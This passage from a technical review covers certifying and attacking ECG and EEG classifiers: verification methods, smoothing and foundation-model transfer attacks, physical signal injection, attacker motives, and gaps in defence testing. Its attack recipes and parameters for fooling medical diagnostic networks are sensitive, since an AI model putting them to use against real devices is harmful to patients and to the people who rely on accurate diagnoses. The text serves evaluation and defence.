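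| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 28.35–32.36 |

At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network has the lower certified accuracy, but the ranges overlap, so it may still be the more robust network. Settling this would take more computation, and the 2,994 timeouts in the table already took about 35 days of running time.

Networks that are easy to certify are also less accurate. At a budget of 8/255, these two CIFAR-10 networks label about 57% of unaltered images correctly. The best adversarially trained network that Pan and colleagues tested still labeled 73.71% of images correctly under AutoAttack at the same budget.

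### Exact verification

Most of the networks that verifiers handle well are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values (on) and replace negative ones with zero (off). Once we know which units are on, the network is a linear formula, and finding its lowest margin within an ℓ∞ budget is a routine calculation. The difficulty is the number of on-off patterns. If 50 units could each be on or off within the budget, there are 2⁵⁰ possible patterns, or about 10¹⁵.

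An exact verifier searches these patterns and rules out many of them at a time. Given unlimited time, it returns either a proof or an adversarial example, so the lower and upper bounds meet. In practice, it often runs out of time or memory.

### Bound propagation

Bound propagation calculates limits on every unit's output, layer by layer, and ends with a lower limit on the margin. If that limit is positive, the input is certified robust. If it is negative, the input may still be robust, because the limits may be loose.

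Suppose an attacker can change one voltage by $t$ µV, where $t$ is between −1 and 1. The network has two hidden units, $h_1=\max(0,t)$ and $h_2=\max(0,-t)$, and its margin is $1.5-h_1-h_2$. Only one unit can be above zero at a time, and neither can exceed 1, so the lowest possible margin is 0.5.

- Interval bounds treat each unit separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which proves nothing.
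- Linear bounds keep track of how each unit depends on $t$. A straight line above each unit gives $h_1\le(1+t)/2$ and $h_2\le(1-t)/2$. These add up to 1, so the margin is at least 0.5.
- Branch and bound splits the problem into cases. If $t$ is positive, $h_2$ is zero and even interval bounds give a margin of at least 0.5. The same holds for $h_1$ if $t$ is negative.

Linear bounds also become loose in a deep network because each layer adds error. Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools in the 2026 competition compute linear bounds on graphics processors and split the cases that remain unproved.

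The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that runs PGD and then linear bounds with no splitting, suggest that splitting matters a great deal. SuperSimple found 1,007 violations of the properties under test, compared with 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. Some of that difference may come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

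Choosing good splits also saves time. Davis et al. (2026) had two verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, evaluate the effects of possible splits before choosing one, and report consistent speedups.

### What size of network can verifiers handle?

In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%). This rate doesn't predict success on a new network, because the people who proposed the problems chose them, often by difficulty.

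The largest network in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) is an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its verification problems let the attacker change only a single pixel. Most of the image classifiers tested with changes to every pixel are much smaller. Those for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and two vision transformers have about 70,000 each and are tested with a perturbation budget of only 1/255.

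A 9,000-sample ECG has about as many input values as the competition's TinyImageNet network, which takes 9,408, so input size alone doesn't rule out exact verification. In the competition task closest to medical signals, networks use sensor readings to predict how long an aircraft part will last. These networks have up to 262,000 parameters and 800 inputs, and the robustness problems allow changes to at most 16 of those inputs.

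### Verifiers can be wrong

A certificate can be wrong if the software that produced it is faulty. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. They counted none from Vibecheck, which came second and was built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

When two tools give conflicting results, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if they can reproduce it. A false proof can therefore go unnoticed if no other tool finds the violation. One set of competition problems tests for false proofs with planted violations that are hard to find with PGD.

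Rounding is another problem, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while a medical device rounds every result. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one computer but not on another. An evaluator should therefore be cautious about a proof whose margin is barely above zero, and should also attack the certified recordings. A successful attack within the certified budget would reveal an error in the proof or in how the evaluator set up the problem.

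### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a new classifier built from the original one. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every sample and returns the label that the original network is most likely to give. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this label stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below

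$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $p$ is a lower confidence bound on the top label's probability under the noise, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability to the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the top label from all others. A change $\delta$ straight towards that boundary lowers the label's probability from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma)$. As long as this probability stays above one half, the top label remains the most probable.

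For $\sigma$ = 0.25 and $p$ = 0.9, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $R$ is about 0.32. In a signal of 3,000 samples, an ℓ∞ change is certain to stay within this radius only if it is smaller than 0.32/√3,000, or about 0.006 per sample. If the preprocessing divided the recording by a standard deviation of 0.2 mV, the noise is 50 µV and the guarantee covers changes of only up to 1.2 µV per sample. Guaranteeing 10 µV with the same $p$ would take about 430 µV of noise, more than the height of a normal P wave.

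*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes other noise distributions that certify regions of different shapes, as well as negative results on what smoothing can achieve.

### What sampling and confidence mean for the guarantee

Nobody can calculate the label's exact probability for a large network, so the evaluator estimates it:

1. Label a small batch of noisy copies and note the most common label.
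2. Label $n$ fresh noisy copies and count how often that label appears.
3. Calculate $p$, a lower bound that is correct with confidence $1-\alpha$.
4. If $p$ is above one half, certify the radius $R$. Otherwise, give no certificate.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) notes that the radius grows with the number of samples. Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, the evaluator can't conclude that $p$ is 1. The table shows the largest possible radius for $\sigma$ = 0.25 and $\alpha$ = 0.001.

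| Noisy copies | p if all agree | Largest R |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 0.95 |

With $\alpha$ = 0.001, each certified radius has up to a 0.1% chance of being too large because of an unlucky draw. Across 1,000 recordings, the evaluator can expect up to one such error on average. Setting $\alpha$ to one in a million keeps the chance of any error across the set below about 0.1%. With 1,000 noisy copies per recording, this stricter setting lowers the largest possible radius only from 0.62 to 0.55.

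Smoothing works with networks of any size, because the evaluator only has to run them. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. At the time, no other certified defence had been shown to be feasible on that dataset. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a typical ImageNet input, changes each value by about a third of one step on the 0–255 pixel scale.

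The device, like the evaluator, has to run the network once for each noisy copy, so a smart watch that uses 1,000 copies runs it 1,000 times per recording. More noise extends the radius only if the network still recognises the signal. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) describes averaging several networks so that predictions vary less under noise. This raises $p$ but usually adds computation.

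### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate covers one recording. Certified accuracy on a test set estimates certified accuracy for similar patients, but the estimate may be wrong at a different hospital or with a different electrode. A device could compute a certificate for each new recording, but the certificate would show only that the label is stable.

A label can be certified as stable and still be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the smoothing procedure to certify regions in which every input gets the attacker's chosen label. A classifier that labels every ECG Normal is certifiably robust on every recording at any budget, but its certified accuracy on the PhysioNet recordings would be about 60%, the share that are Normal.

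The proof also covers only the exact system that the evaluator analysed. A certificate for a smoothed classifier doesn't apply to the original network running without noise. If the manufacturer compresses the network to fit on a watch, the compressed version needs a new proof. A certificate for the network alone may not cover changes to the raw voltages, because preprocessing divides the trace by its standard deviation, which those changes also affect.

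A proof also cannot show that the norm and budget make clinical sense. Tramèr and colleagues tested a certified digit network that kept predicting the original digit even when a change within the budget had turned it into a different one.

### An EEG study in which "certificates fail"

In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) argues that a certificate can remain valid while a brain-computer interface becomes unreliable. The study used EEG recordings from nine people who imagined one of four movements. For each person, Bindra trained the classifiers on one session and tested them on another.

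The main model was EEGNet, a convolutional network with 2,484 parameters. Two older methods served as comparisons. Common spatial patterns (CSP) combines the electrodes' signals into new ones that differ in strength between movements, and passes them to a linear classifier. Filter-bank CSP (FBCSP) does this separately in eight frequency bands. Bindra attacked all three with 40-step PGD and two restarts. Each figure in the table is the average clean accuracy minus the average drop in accuracy, in percent. Guessing would give 25%.

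| ε | EEGNet | CSP | FBCSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.4 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
| 0.05 | 53.7 | 52.1 | 56.4 |
| 0.10 | 48.5 | 45.3 | 52.3 |
| 0.25 | 33.7 | 25.1 | 37.3 |
| 0.50 | 17.2 | 6.8 | 18.3 |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

The certificate for EEGNet relies on a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how much the network can magnify a change to its input. If the input changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the logits change by at most $L\varepsilon$. Bindra found that the observed changes in the logits stayed below $L\varepsilon$ for all nine people at every budget.

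This check can't fail if $L$ is correct and both sides use the same norm, because the limit is a theorem. Passing it also doesn't show that the label stays the same. Guaranteeing that requires a margin above about $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, because the true class's logit can fall while another rises. For example, if $L$ = 100 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.05, the logits can change by up to 5, so a recording with a margin of 2 has no guarantee.

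Bindra also calculated this condition, and no recording met it at any nonzero budget. EEGNet's certified accuracy was therefore zero at all of those budgets, which is consistent with the attack results. The "failure" in the study came from treating a limit on output movement as evidence of safety. A valid certificate for the label would rule out every successful attack within its budget and norm.

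Bindra acknowledges that $L$ is a loose estimate. It is the product of each layer's largest possible magnification, but a single input rarely triggers all of these at once. Six layers that each magnify by at most 3 give a limit of 729, even if the network never magnifies any real recording by more than 20. Developers can also train a network to keep $L$ small, which researchers have tried for ECGs.

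The study claims that the gap between certificate and behaviour doesn't depend on the type of model, but it computed no certificates for CSP or FBCSP. The results for those two models show only that PGD also works on them. The paper also doesn't state the norm of the PGD budget. If the budget was measured in ℓ∞ and the Lipschitz limit in ℓ2, the attack could make changes far larger than the limit covers.

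Bindra then disturbed the EEGNet inputs without computing an attack. The table shows some of the results.

| Disturbance | Severity | Drop in accuracy (points) | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the high-beta frequency band | 0.5 | 31.9 | 72% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.5 | 30.9 | 69% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.7 | 16% |
| Scaled amplitude | 0.5 | 29.6 | 64% |
| Lost channels | 0.5 | 28.7 | 65% |
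| Lost channels | 0.1 | 15.6 | 42% |
| Shift in time | 32 | 1.7 | 12% |

The losses at severity 0.5 are similar to the 25.7-point loss under PGD at $\varepsilon$ = 0.25, but without a norm for PGD we can't compare the sizes of the changes to the signals. Bindra applied the disturbances after preprocessing, so they don't fully represent faults in a real device. For example, if an amplifier halved every voltage, rescaling each recording to a standard deviation of 1 would undo the change. The result for lost channels is more worrying, because rescaling can't restore a missing signal.

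Bindra suggests replacing the global constant with tighter estimates around real recordings. A branch-and-bound verifier would be another option, since EEGNet is much smaller than many of the networks in the verification competitions. If the verifier supports all of EEGNet's operations, it might certify some recordings at small budgets where the Lipschitz limit certifies none.

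## How have ECG and EEG classifiers been attacked?

Researchers who had full knowledge of an ECG classifier and could edit stored recordings have made the classifier mislabel most of the ones they tried. Researchers have also fooled EEG classifiers without access to the final model. Attacks succeeded far less often when researchers injected a signal into a live ECG. All of these attacks were research demonstrations, and none of the studies describes an attack on a real patient.

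### Smoothing the perturbation

An ordinary ℓ∞ PGD step moves every voltage by the same amount, up or down. On an ECG the result contains small square waves, which a heart doesn't produce. Han and colleagues therefore optimised a list of values $\theta$, one for each voltage sample, and added only a smoothed version of it to the recording:

$$x_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = x + \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\theta \circledast K(s_i,\sigma_i).$$

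Here $\circledast$ stands for convolution, which replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The weights come from a Gaussian kernel $K$ that covers $s_i$ samples and gives the most weight to the middle one. A larger $\sigma_i$ spreads the weight more evenly. The attack averages over five kernels, with widths of 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 samples and $\sigma$ of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. At 300 samples a second, the widest covers 63 milliseconds.

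The weights in each kernel are positive and add up to 1, so the smoothed change can't exceed the largest value in $\theta$. If $\theta$ alternates between +10 and −10 from one sample to the next, smoothing shrinks the change to about 0.4. If $\theta$ stays at 10 for longer than the widest kernel, the change still reaches 10. The attack therefore has to fool the network mainly with slow changes.

The attack starts with 20 steps of ordinary PGD on the recording, with $\varepsilon$ = 10 and a step size of 1, and uses the resulting perturbation as the initial $\theta$. It then takes 40 PGD steps on $\theta$, keeping every value between −10 and 10. The gradient passes through the smoothing, so these steps account for its effect. Smoothing a finished PGD perturbation instead could remove the part that fools the network.

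The unit of the 10 is uncertain. Jia and Liao read it as 10 µV, which is plausible because 10 mV or 10 standard deviations would be far larger than the signal. Anyone repeating the attack should check how the code scales its input.

Han and colleagues trained the network on 90% of the PhysioNet recordings and attacked the rest, changing 74% of the network's correct classifications. Han, Hu and colleagues (2020) published the work in *Nature Medicine* as *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack*. A Medical Xpress (2020) news report on that version also gives 74%, but as the share of normal ECGs that the network mistook for AF, whereas the figure in the preprint covers all four classes.

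### What the clinicians noticed

Two clinicians, a general medicine specialist and a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, put 98.6% of the altered traces in the same class as the originals. The preprint also gives 98.6% as the share of altered traces that the network misdiagnosed, which appears to be a mix-up between the clinicians' judgement and the attack's success rate.

In a second test, the clinicians had to tell the altered trace from the original in 100 pairs for each attack. They were right 95% of the time for ordinary PGD and 62% for the smooth attack, compared with 50% for guessing. The preprint's claim that the smooth examples are indistinguishable from real ECGs is a little too strong, because the heart specialist got 65% right, and someone guessing on 100 pairs would do that well less than 1% of the time. Without the original for comparison, the change would be harder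 to spot.

Han and colleagues also tested how precise the perturbation has to be. They made 1,000 versions of one adversarial example by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 5 to its perturbation, smoothing the result and clipping it to the budget. All of them still fooled the network. Across the test set, noisy versions still fooled the network for 87.6% of the recordings that the attack had altered successfully. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control every voltage exactly. But ordinary noise is unlikely to turn a clean recording into an adversarial example. The experiment didn't test this, because it started from recordings that already fooled the network.

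### Measuring roughness instead of height

*ECGadv* attacks a 34-layer network trained on the same PhysioNet data. *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training* (2022) likens it to the Carlini-Wagner attack and Han and colleagues' method to PGD. With white-box access, *ECGadv* looks for the least noticeable change that produces a chosen wrong label. It measures how noticeable a change is by the variance of the steps between neighbouring values:

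$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \mathrm{var}(\delta_i-\delta_{i-1}).$$

*ECGadv* uses the variance because people compare line graphs by their overall shape. Dynamic time warping, an established measure of shape that allows for stretching in time, took about 12 seconds per attack step in the version tested, compared with 0.05 seconds for the variance. *ECGadv* describes a perturbation that scores zero on this measure as a constant shift, but a steadily rising line also scores zero. The measure therefore does little to limit slow baseline drift.

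For each of the 12 combinations of true and target label, the attack succeeded on at least 99.7% of recordings. When it used the squared ℓ2 norm instead of the variance, the lowest rate was 95%. These rates are hard to compare with the 74% above because *ECGadv* sets no fixed budget for this attack. A search that can keep enlarging the change will nearly always succeed eventually, so the size of the change is a better measure of the network's robustness than the success rate.

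Three cardiologists labelled 12 original traces and 36 altered versions, and gave every altered trace the same class as its original. They attributed the small disturbances to instrument noise. They based their labels on the intervals between peaks, and most of the changes were in the valleys.

### Waveforms prepared in advance

An attacker who injects a signal during a recording can't see the whole trace beforehand. *ECGadv* simulated this case by computing one perturbation from one recording, averaging the loss over random time shifts and removing the frequencies that a typical ECG device filters out. It then added the perturbation to 100 other recordings with the same true label, at 200 random shifts. The targeted attack succeeded 99.64% of the time.

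The simulation favored the attacker. The waveform lasted the full 30 seconds, the attacker knew the class of the patient's ECG, and the search required the change to exceed a set minimum. Shorter waveforms succeeded much less often for most combinations of labels.

*Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* tested the idea with hardware. Its target classifier cuts the ECG into heartbeats and labels each one. The injected waveform is shorter than a heartbeat and must pass through a filter that keeps only 0.5–50 Hz. If it is too tall, the software may count it as an extra heartbeat. In simulation, a waveform 19% as tall as a heartbeat made the classifier report a premature atrial beat 65.4% of the time, and one 40% as tall made it report a premature ventricular beat 56.2% of the time.

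The team then wired a signal generator into the equipment while recording a healthy volunteer. In each two-minute session, they injected one of two waveforms 40 times. On average, one waveform produced about five extra atrial beats per session and the other about three extra ventricular beats. The success rate was therefore roughly 8–12%, even though the team had computed the waveforms with full knowledge of the classifier. Part of the loss in effectiveness probably came from the equipment and from stretching the waveform to fit an average heartbeat.

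Even without an attack, the classifier mislabelled an average of 11.6 of the volunteer's normal beats per session as premature atrial beats. The attack added fewer than half that many false alarms. The injected waveforms were also visible enough that a specialist looking at the trace would probably become suspicious.

Jia and Liao's SCAR attack, from December 2025, also uses one waveform for every recording, but adds it digitally. They computed the waveform with white-box access to a network, keeping it below 15 Hz and smoothing it with a 50-millisecond window during the search. Its success rate on that network was 82.46%, close to the 80.27% of an older method that had the same limits but applied its filters only after the search. Smoothing the waveform during the search therefore made little difference on that network.

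SCAR did much better than the older method on one other network but slightly worse on another, which combines convolutions with a transformer. There, SCAR succeeded on 30.95% of recordings and the older method on 34.78%. On two other ECG datasets, SCAR succeeded on 29.20% and 35.38% of recordings.

### Attacking a private EEG classifier through a public one

Most research on EEG attacks has assumed that the attacker has the complete classifier, a way to query it, or another classifier for the same task. Some attacks change the signal at only a few electrodes or moments, and one from 2022 adds physical constraints. A newer possibility is to attack through EEG foundation models, which are networks trained on large, varied collections of EEG recordings. The main part of such a model, the encoder, turns a recording into a list of numbers called features. Developers can download an encoder and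 build their own classifier on it.

Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, asked whether someone with the public encoder could fool these private classifiers without sending them any queries. The attacker also needs some labelled recordings for the same task, 20 per class in the main tests. The attack works as follows:

1. Run the labelled recordings through the public encoder to get their features.
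2. Rescale the features so that directions in which recordings of the same class vary a lot count for less. Then average the features of each class to get a prototype.
3. Compare the target recording's features with each prototype, and treat the similarities as logits.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss from these logits and take one FGSM step through the encoder.

The ℓ∞ budget was 0.1 after rescaling each channel to a standard deviation of 1. For a channel with a standard deviation of 10 µV, this allows a change of up to 1 µV.

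The table shows results for a task in which people imagined one of four movements. Cong and colleagues tested each classifier on people who were not in its training data. The figures are balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) in percent. Guessing would give 25%. Linear probing trains only a new last layer, while fine-tuning also retrains the encoder.

| Encoder | Training of the private classifier | No attack | Random noise | SW-ProxyCE |
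|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | Linear probing | 47.96 | 47.55 | 23.61 |
| LaBraM | Fine-tuning | 52.28 | 51.99 | 36.96 |
| Neuro-GPT | Linear probing | 41.22 | 40.91 | 15.57 |
| Neuro-GPT | Fine-tuning | 54.88 | 54.46 | 38.58 |
| CBraMod | Linear probing | 45.37 | 45.33 | 13.45 |
| CBraMod | Fine-tuning | 53.65 | 53.74 | 46.82 |
| MIRepNet | Linear probing | 49.69 | 49.58 | 5.63 |
| MIRepNet | Fine-tuning | 58.33 | 58.06 | 9.72 |

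The first three encoders are general-purpose, while MIRepNet is trained specifically for imagined movement. For classifiers built from the general-purpose encoders, the attack lowered balanced accuracy across three tasks by an average of 31.78 points with linear probing and 14.02 points with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so a perturbation computed on the public version is less effective against the private one. However, fine-tuning gave MIRepNet almost no protection.

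In these tests, the attacker's labelled recordings came from the same dataset as the private classifier's training data. A real attacker might have only recordings from other people and other equipment. Cong and colleagues tested this case on the six classifiers built from general-purpose encoders, using 74 recordings per class from one person in a different dataset. The average loss was 16.70 points, compared with 20.06 points when the attacker used 20 recordings per class from the original dataset. Keeping the final classifier secret is therefore weak protection if its encoder is public. The attack takes only one gradient step, so a stronger attack with the same access might do more damage.

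Attackers can also target EEG classifiers to impersonate someone. Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, attacked systems that use EEG to check a person's identity. The attacker starts with a stolen recording, which can be anyone's, and submits altered versions, seeing only whether the system accepts each one. An algorithm tries eight kinds of alteration, such as adding noise or shuffling segments, and learns which work best.

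The systems performed poorly on recordings of people at rest, even without an attack. When wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections were set to be equally likely, each error rate was between about 31% and 50%. An attacker could simply submit someone else's recording to such a system unaltered.

### How signals differ from images

Most ECG and EEG systems filter a signal before classifying it, and the filter can remove a perturbation. At 300 samples a second, a perturbation that changes sign at every sample has a frequency of 150 Hz. The heartbeat classifier discards everything above 50 Hz, so this perturbation would never reach its network. Cong and colleagues added their perturbations after filtering, resampling and rescaling. One of their seizure detectors receives only frequencies of 4–32 Hz, so an attacker who could edit only the raw EEG would have trouble getting a jagged FGSM perturbation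 through the filter.

The channels of a recording also depend on one another. In a standard 12-lead ECG, lead III equals lead II minus lead I. If an attacker raises leads I and II by 0.1 mV each, lead III must stay the same, and software can easily check that it does. Jia and Liao limit the height, frequency and smoothness of their waveform, but these limits don't enforce the relation between leads.

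A similar problem may affect the MIRepNet results. That encoder takes 45 channels, which the preprocessing interpolates from 22 electrodes. An attack that changes all 45 channels separately can create inputs that no recording from those 22 electrodes could produce. This may explain some of MIRepNet's unusually large losses.

Poor timing can misplace an injected waveform and also change the scale of the rest of the beat. The heartbeat classifier rescales each beat so that its values run from 0 to 1. If the injected waveform lands on the main spike, it raises the maximum, and the rescaling then shrinks the rest of the beat. An attacker who edits a stored file doesn't have this problem.

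Some medical labels depend on very small features. A change to the ST segment large enough to imitate a heart attack can leave the intervals between heartbeats, and therefore the rhythm, unchanged.

### How much damage does ordinary noise do?

In *Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise*, Venton, Harris and colleagues (2021) measured how common kinds of noise affect ECG classifiers. They filtered ECGs from 2,678 people with AF, a lowered ST segment or a normal ECG, then added real noise from baseline wander, electrode movement and motion artefacts. The networks classified two kinds of image computed from the ECG. The scalogram shows how strong each frequency is over time, and the attractor captures the shape of the waveform but leaves out the heart rate.

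They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of a class's recordings that the network labels correctly with the share of recordings given that label that belong to the class. A perfect score is 1. With clean training and test data, the scores were 0.79 for scalograms and 0.70 for attractors.

When they tested the same networks on noisy recordings, baseline wander lowered the scores by less than 0.04. Electrode movement, motion artefacts and the combination of all three noise types lowered them by about 0.1 for scalograms and nearly 0.2 for attractors. Scores fell most for normal ECGs. Networks trained on the combined noise lost less than 0.05 when tested on clean recordings.

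This noise was much larger than the perturbations in the smooth attack. Venton and colleagues scaled the combined noise to between 5 and 10 decibels below the signal, so its typical size was 32–56% of the signal's, or about 60 to 110 µV for a trace with a standard deviation of 0.2 mV. If Han and colleagues' limit was 10 µV, their attack changed 74% of correct labels with perturbations at most a sixth as large. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different networks, recordings and measures, but it fits the earlier calculation, in which random changes mostly cancelled while computed ones added up.

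Some classifiers are more sensitive to random noise. In Cong and colleagues' emotion-recognition task, the balanced accuracy of one LaBraM classifier fell from 78.25% to 60.96% under random noise and to 29.47% under the attack. Noise tests are still useful alongside attacks, because a worst-case search doesn't show how often a loose electrode will cause an error.

### Who would alter a signal, and why?

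The clearest motive for attacking these classifiers is money. *ECGadv* uses an argument by Finlayson and colleagues, who studied attacks on medical imaging classifiers. Hospitals, doctors and insurers may come to use neural network outputs to decide what to bill and reimburse, so a false diagnosis could be profitable. *ECGadv* also cites a cardiologist's conviction for billing fraud, which is evidence of the motive, but doesn't present it as an adversarial attack.

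*Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals* compares four possible attackers. Patients might hide an arrhythmia to avoid the cost of treatment. They have physical access to the device but are unlikely to know the network's parameters. Insurers and pharmacies may have the most to gain but can rarely access the device. Manufacturers could build the attack into the hardware and trigger it remotely. Hospital staff are the most likely attackers, according to the paper, because they maintain the devices and may have inside knowledge of the classifier.

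A hospital insider may have easier options than an adversarial example, such as changing the written diagnosis or running unnecessary tests. An adversarial example is most useful when the insider controls the recording but someone else makes the diagnosis from it, as when an insurer runs its own classifier to check claims. The insurer could still catch the attack by asking a cardiologist to read a sample of the traces, since the cardiologists in these studies usually gave altered traces their original class.

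Remote interference with a device is also possible in principle. *ECGadv* reports that researchers in 2013 used weak electromagnetic signals to disturb the measurements of cardiac devices, though they did not try to produce a particular diagnosis. *ECGadv* did not combine this interference with its own attack, for lack of equipment.

According to Medical Xpress, Han and colleagues accept that their attack would be hard to carry out on a real device, because it needs direct access to the data. They still recommend testing AI-based medical devices for such weaknesses before approval. In the abstract of the journal version, they advise particular care with ECGs that someone may have altered, especially where there are incentives to cause a wrong diagnosis.

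Han and colleagues also argue that sensitivity to tiny perturbations is a concern even without an attacker. Clinicians rely on coarse features, such as the interval between heartbeats and the shape of the P wave, which tiny perturbations hardly affect. A network whose diagnosis changes after such a perturbation must be using finer features, and these may also differ between recorders or hospitals. The argument is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. To test it, an evaluator could check whether the classifiers with the lowest robust accuracy also lose the most accuracy on recordings from a new device.

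## How well have defences for ECG and EEG classifiers been tested?

Developers of defences for ECG and EEG classifiers usually test them with PGD or the smooth attack, and seldom use tests that could find weaknesses those attacks miss. Of seven papers from 2021 to 2026, only one ran a gradient-free attack on its own defence, and none gave its budgets in microvolts. Most of the defences raised accuracy under the attacks their developers chose.

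### Seven defences and their reported results

Ma and Liang (2021), in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, train a network to be less sensitive to small changes in each recording. A ReLU network is linear close to an input, so changing every sample in the recording by up to $\varepsilon$ moves the true class's logit $z_y$ by at most $\varepsilon\lVert w_y\rVert_1$, where $w_y$ holds the logit's slopes and the ℓ1 norm adds up their absolute values. The noise-to-signal ratio (NSR) is this limit divided by $|z_y|$, and the training loss includes a penalty that grows with the NSR.

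Adversarial distillation training (ADT), from *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, trains one network on clean and smoothly perturbed recordings. It then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce the first network's output probabilities, again with perturbed recordings in the training data.

Chen, Si and colleagues (2024) redesign the network in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*. Their CASLCNet gives less weight to internal channels that matter little for the predicted class, and its final layers can't magnify a change in the features they receive. In *CPR*, Jia and Liao (2025) train a network to separate the waves of the heartbeat from the background and to base its diagnosis on the waves.

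Hossain, Kamran and colleagues (2021), in *ECG-ATK-GAN*, train a classifier on heartbeats altered by six attacks, alongside a generator that produces more altered heartbeats. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, average the outputs of three networks and train them to use different features, so that one perturbation is less likely to fool all three. If the networks disagree, the system can pass the recording to a clinician.

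In *AERIAL*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) ask whether compressing an EEG classifier to fit a small device also protects it from attacks. They remove the network's smallest weights (pruning) or store its numbers in 8 bits instead of 32 (quantisation). Neither method was designed as a defence, but quantisation can make a network look robust by making its gradients less useful to attacks. They also cite defences designed for EEG, such as alignment-based adversarial training (2024), and a 2025 benchmark that compares such defences.

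The table gives one result per paper from the developers' own tests. The figures are percentages of correct labels, except for CPR's, which are F1 scores. The ECG-ATK-GAN figures are calculated from the paper's results for each class, because its headline accuracies measure something else. MIT-BIH is a set of single heartbeats, CPSC2018 and PTB-XL contain 12-lead recordings, and BCI IV-2a contains EEGs of people imagining movements. MI-FGSM repeats FGSM in small steps and carries over part of each earlier gradient.

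| Defence | Data | Budget as stated | Attack | No attack | Under attack | Undefended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSR | CPSC2018 | 0.01 | PGD | 83.3 | 67.3 | 0.4 |
| ADT | PhysioNet 2017 | 10 | PGD | about 86 | 81.2 | 39.1 |
| CASLCNet | CPSC2018 | 0.01 | MI-FGSM | 84.9 | 61.3 | Not reported |
| CPR | PTB-XL | Not reported | Smooth | 0.793 | 0.632 | 0.532 |
| ECG-ATK-GAN | MIT-BIH | 0.01 | Boundary | about 98 | about 86 | Not reported |
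| Decorrelated ensemble | PhysioNet 2017 | 10 | PGD | 84.4 | 68.2 | 66.8 (ordinary ensemble) |
| 8-bit EEGNet | BCI IV-2a | 0.005 | PGD | 57.4 | 22.6 | 22.8 (32-bit) |

The rows are not comparable because the data, scaling and attacks differ. For CPSC2018, Ma and Liang divide each lead by its largest absolute value. A budget of 0.01 therefore allows changes of 15 µV on a lead that peaks at 1.5 mV, but only 5 µV on a lead that peaks at 0.5 mV.

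### Which tests the papers report

In the next table, "not reported" means that the paper doesn't describe such a test. This isn't evidence that the defence would fail the test.

| Defence | Adaptive attack | Gradient-free attack | Transfer attack | Convergence check | Physical units | Patient-level split | Released code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSR | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No | Not reported | Yes |
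| ADT | Not reported | On undefended networks only | Yes | Smoothing steps only | No | Not reported | Unclear |
| CASLCNet | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No | Not reported | Not reported |
| CPR | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No | Yes, standard folds | Not reported |
| ECG-ATK-GAN | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | No | Not reported | Yes |
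| Decorrelated ensemble | Partly: all three networks | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | No | Not reported | Yes |
| Compressed EEG networks | Partly: gradients pass through rounding | Not reported | Yes, both ways | Yes | No | No: same people, separate sessions | Not reported |

A patient-level split puts all of a person's recordings in either the training data or the test data. Without it, a network can score well by recognising people it has already seen. PTB-XL's standard folds keep each patient's recordings together.

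### A thin evaluation: CASLCNet on CPSC2018

Chen and colleagues report a robustness score of 83.01% for CASLCNet on CPSC2018 under PGD, more than 30 points above earlier methods. The score is the geometric mean of clean accuracy and the average accuracy over perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.1. The underlying accuracies, measured on 450 test recordings, look odd compared with those Ma and Liang published for NSR.

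| ε | CASLCNet, PGD | CASLCNet, MI-FGSM | NSR, PGD |
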